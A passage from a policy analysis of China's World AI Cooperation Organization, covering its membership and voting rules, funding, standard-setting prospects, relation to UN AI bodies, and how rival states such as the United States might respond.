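The early months matter more. The organisation comes into being after three ratifications, and China has provided the first. The agreement leaves much for the Council to decide, including the financial regulations and, Magliveras presumes, the chairperson's powers, which the rules of procedure would have to settle. With only three members, two are enough for a valid meeting. Magliveras worries that a single vote could then carry a decision. That could happen only if the other member abstained, but two like-minded governments could still write the internal rules for 35 others. In the trade talks,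 having a text ready mattered more than moving first. China can do both here, because its officials can bring draft rules to a very small first meeting.

Funding is another route to control. The Council sets each member's contribution using the ten classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, plus its additional class for the poorest countries. It can also accept donations from governments, companies and individuals, provided they don't distort the organisation's purposes. If members' contributions are small, China may pay for most of the work, just as Britain funds the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. But independent experts control that report's text, whereas WAICO's secretariat will answer to governments.

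Hosting an international organization's headquarters gives a state only limited influence over its rules. The OECD is based in Paris, yet its AI principles show little visible influence from French policy. Hosting helps if the host country's officials get a large share of the secretariat's jobs as a result. The OECD's staff managed the revision of its definition of an AI system, and the revised definition later became EU law.

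Other members also cannot easily rewrite the agreement against China's wishes. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

### May it set standards?

One of WAICO's functions is to align and coordinate its members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. RCC, a regional communications body to which six of WAICO's founders belong, calls this "harmonizing technical standards" in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Magliveras goes further and imagines the organisation producing legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. That seems optimistic, because a power to coordinate normally leaves each government free to decide.

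Standards can acquire legal force indirectly, however. The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires its members to base technical regulations on any relevant international standards. A country that required AI products to meet a WAICO standard could argue that it was following this rule. But in a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, WTO judges refused to treat a standard as international partly because new countries could join the body behind it only by invitation. The same objection could apply to WAICO because the Council has the right to approve new members.

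Chinese descriptions of the project have changed since 2025, when Ma Zhaoxu, a senior diplomat, expected the body to begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. An opinion article in state media (CGTN, 2025) described voting rights for companies and tiered membership, though it may never have reflected an official draft. Under the signed agreement, member states make the decisions and companies may only donate. By November the foreign ministry was stressing practical cooperation and help for developing countries, and its spokesman did not mention guidelines.

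### The UN's own panel and dialogue

The UN had meanwhile created two bodies that neither power controls. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. Costa Rica and Spain led the drafting of the details. The fourth revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), limited both bodies to non-military AI in July 2025. The General Assembly kept that limit in the resolution it adopted in August.

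In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts, and the United States was one of only two countries to vote against. The experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise evidence without recommending particular policies. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July, within days of the signing in Shanghai.

Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, has suggested that China will use WAICO to influence UN discussions. Magliveras agrees that this is possible and thinks WAICO's work could become a main basis for any legal instrument the panel had to draft. That is unlikely for now, because the panel's experts are not supposed to write rules.

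The dialogue gives China a better opening. The organisation's 38 governments are about half as many as the 79 that voted in the General Assembly to open Russia's cybercrime talks. But many of the 38 would probably have sided with China anyway, so that number overstates the support the organisation adds.

### The case that the first author will keep an advantage

Michael Caster, of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, says in CEIAS's collection of expert comments, *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), that an institution matters because it can convene governments, train officials, set technical standards and build lasting networks. Over time, he argues, everyone comes to regard its ways of working as good practice. WAICO could have this effect without replacing any existing forum, because its members can take those ways of working into the UN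 and other bodies.

The earlier cases support parts of this argument. The Council of Europe's training office helped governments write cybercrime laws on the Budapest model, and the Dutch-funded courses spread the Tallinn Manual. Global Times' *Beyond competition* (2026) reports that China has promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, along with cooperation centres for Southeast Asia, Africa, the Arab states, Latin America and others. If all the places went to the 37 other signatories, each would get about 27 a year. That is a modest number for a large country, but Togo or Dominica may have fewer officials than that working on AI.

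The early success of the Tallinn Manual suggests that timing strengthens the case. AI practice also changes quickly, so regulators may borrow the wording of whoever answers a new question first.

A government looking for general AI rules can already choose among the OECD principles, the Hiroshima code, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty. There are still few rival texts on narrower matters, such as how to test whether a model might escape human control or what counts as a serious incident, so an early author could gain most there. WAICO has done no visible work on these subjects, but the British and American testing institutes have.

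China could also gain influence through model laws, a mechanism that deserves more attention than Caster gives it. Governments with little negotiating capacity copied much of their trade agreements from existing templates. Many WAICO members also have little negotiating capacity, and they have no AI law. If the WAICO secretariat offered them a competent model law, some would probably adopt most of it, and later agreements would then start from definitions that Chinese officials had helped to write. Offering a model law would cost little and would not need a UN vote.

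### The case that companies and markets will decide

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, thinks it may be a mistake to start by treating WAICO as a rule-making body. Based on the evidence so far, Blablová sees it mostly as a container for projects that China was already running with individual countries. If so, norms might spread through infrastructure and AI models rather than documents. A ministry that builds its services on a Chinese model also adopts its developers' choices about safety and content.

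Download figures for openly released models, which anyone can download and modify, point in this direction. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, ChinaTechNews reports, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama during 2026. Downloads are a crude measure, because one developer's software may fetch the same model thousands of times. They also leave out the American companies with the strongest models, because those companies mostly sell access to their models instead of releasing them.

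Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in the same collection that China wants open models to become the global default. But nobody can charge much for a model that anyone may copy, so the companies expected to carry out this plan may run short of money.

Open release also weakens the link between models and norms, because anyone can retrain an open model and remove its refusals. Its maker therefore has less say over how people use it than a company that sells access through its own servers. Influence through markets may favour American firms more than the download figures suggest, although Washington can damage that influence. Blablová thinks that confusing and rapidly changing American rules on foreign access to models make China look like the steadier partner.

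States can also regulate AI through domestic law. According to Magliveras, the EU will probably never join WAICO because it already has its AI Act. The United States can control chip exports on its own.

So far companies have influenced international texts, such as the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments, more than those texts have influenced companies. The best counterexample is the OECD's definition of an AI system, which companies now have to comply with under EU law. Early authorship seems to matter when a legislature or regulator adopts the wording. Otherwise the second view is stronger for now.

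### The two powers and the four premises

China clearly controls the first draft at WAICO, which Magliveras describes as multilateral in nature but devised and so far carried out by one state. The United States wrote its 2024 resolution and, through the companies' commitments, supplied much of the Hiroshima code. Since 2025 it has mostly written drafts for groups it selects. These drafts face less resistance, but fewer countries accept them.

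Wording from both countries seems to have survived, but mainly where nobody opposed it. The agreement's purposes include an open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment for AI development, which comes from China's 2023 complaint about coercive measures. They also include "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI, which is the American phrase with "ethical" added. By July 2026 that phrase was more accepted in Shanghai than in Washington or the G7.

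WAICO has 38 signatures, well under a third of the world's states, and one ratification as far as is publicly known. The UN General Assembly adopted the 2024 American resolution by consensus, but it was not binding, and the US government has since changed its position. Of the countries that matter most for advanced AI, the main one missing from each power's rule-making efforts is the other power.

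Neither the United States nor China can be confident that its words will keep their meaning. In Shanghai, Chinese and other officials will decide what "trustworthy" requires. Caster expects China to promote a model in which state sovereignty over the internet leaves little room for human-rights law. China faces the same problem in the UN, where its capacity-building resolution can be used to justify an American training programme as easily as a Chinese one.

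### What a state can do when its rival convenes first

A government in this position can join the process and try to change the text, stay away, or set up its own forum. Governments in the cases above have tried all three, with very different results.

| Response | Case | What the state gained | What it didn't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join and amend | Canada and New Zealand in the UN cybercrime talks | Safeguards they had proposed | A treaty that ended the subject, since talks on a protocol follow |
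| Join and amend | China and the American AI resolution of 2024 | Goodwill, and support for its own resolution | Any limit on export controls |
| Stay away | Russia and the Budapest Convention | No obligations | Any say over a treaty that now has 84 parties |
| Stay away | United States and the Pacific trade agreement, after 2017 | No obligations | Tariff cuts, and many of its own clauses |
| Parallel forum | Russia's computer-crime treaty of 2001 | A text it liked | Loyalty: six of the twelve signatories later joined the Budapest Convention |
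| Parallel forum | United States beside the Dutch and Korean military AI summits | 58 endorsements for its own declaration | China's endorsement |

States that join talks started by others have the best record of influencing content. Canada and New Zealand are examples, and so is the United States, which kept a ban on hate speech out of the Budapest Convention. The United States also helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty and weakened its obligations on private companies, which ended up less strict than many Europeans wanted. It signed the treaty in 2024 but has not ratified it, while the EU ratified in May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is therefore committed to a text that the United States weakened but is not bound by.

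Joining also lends the process legitimacy, as it did in the cybercrime talks. A state that stays away withholds that legitimacy and avoids obligations, but it rarely stops the others. The Budapest Convention and the Pacific trade agreement both went ahead despite a major power's absence, and the UN's AI panel went ahead despite the American vote against it. A boycott does more damage when the rule can't work without the absent state. Endorsements at the military AI summits fell sharply when the United States stopped signing. If China refused an agreement on testing frontier models, American companies would have a reason to refuse it too.

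A parallel forum can improve a state's bargaining position even if the forum is unpopular, because it gives the state an outside option. WAICO gives developing countries a little more leverage with Washington, and Pax Silica does the same for America's partners with Beijing. Over time, such forums tend to lose members or merge. The Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had promoted, became part of an "integrated partnership" with the OECD (2024) because running two bodies with similar members and aims made little sense.

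Some governments also like to belong to both Chinese-led and Western-led agreements. Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the Shanghai agreement. Brazil and Kazakhstan are founders of WAICO and parties to the Budapest Convention. If the United States sent a letter demanding a choice, it would be asking such countries to give up something useful, and the draft, as reported, relied more on a warning than on an offer. The letter might work on close allies that depend on American chips, but few of them are likely to join WAICO anyway.

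The United States and its allies therefore have a reason to consider joining WAICO. If 20 of them joined the 38 signatories and all 58 members voted, a two-thirds majority would take 39 votes, so the original 38 could no longer pass anything by themselves. Nineteen new members would not be enough, because two thirds of 57 is exactly 38. However, the Council has to approve applications and could turn away a group that had plainly come to block decisions. Refusing them would embarrass China, which has said it welcomes more members, and would weaken any claim that WAICO's standards are international.

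The Trump administration is very unlikely to try this. Joining is a more realistic option for a middle power such as India or South Korea, which would do better to join before the Council settles its rules of procedure than after. If the organisation turned out mainly to serve Chinese policy, the member could leave at a year's notice, though it would already have lent its name to the project.
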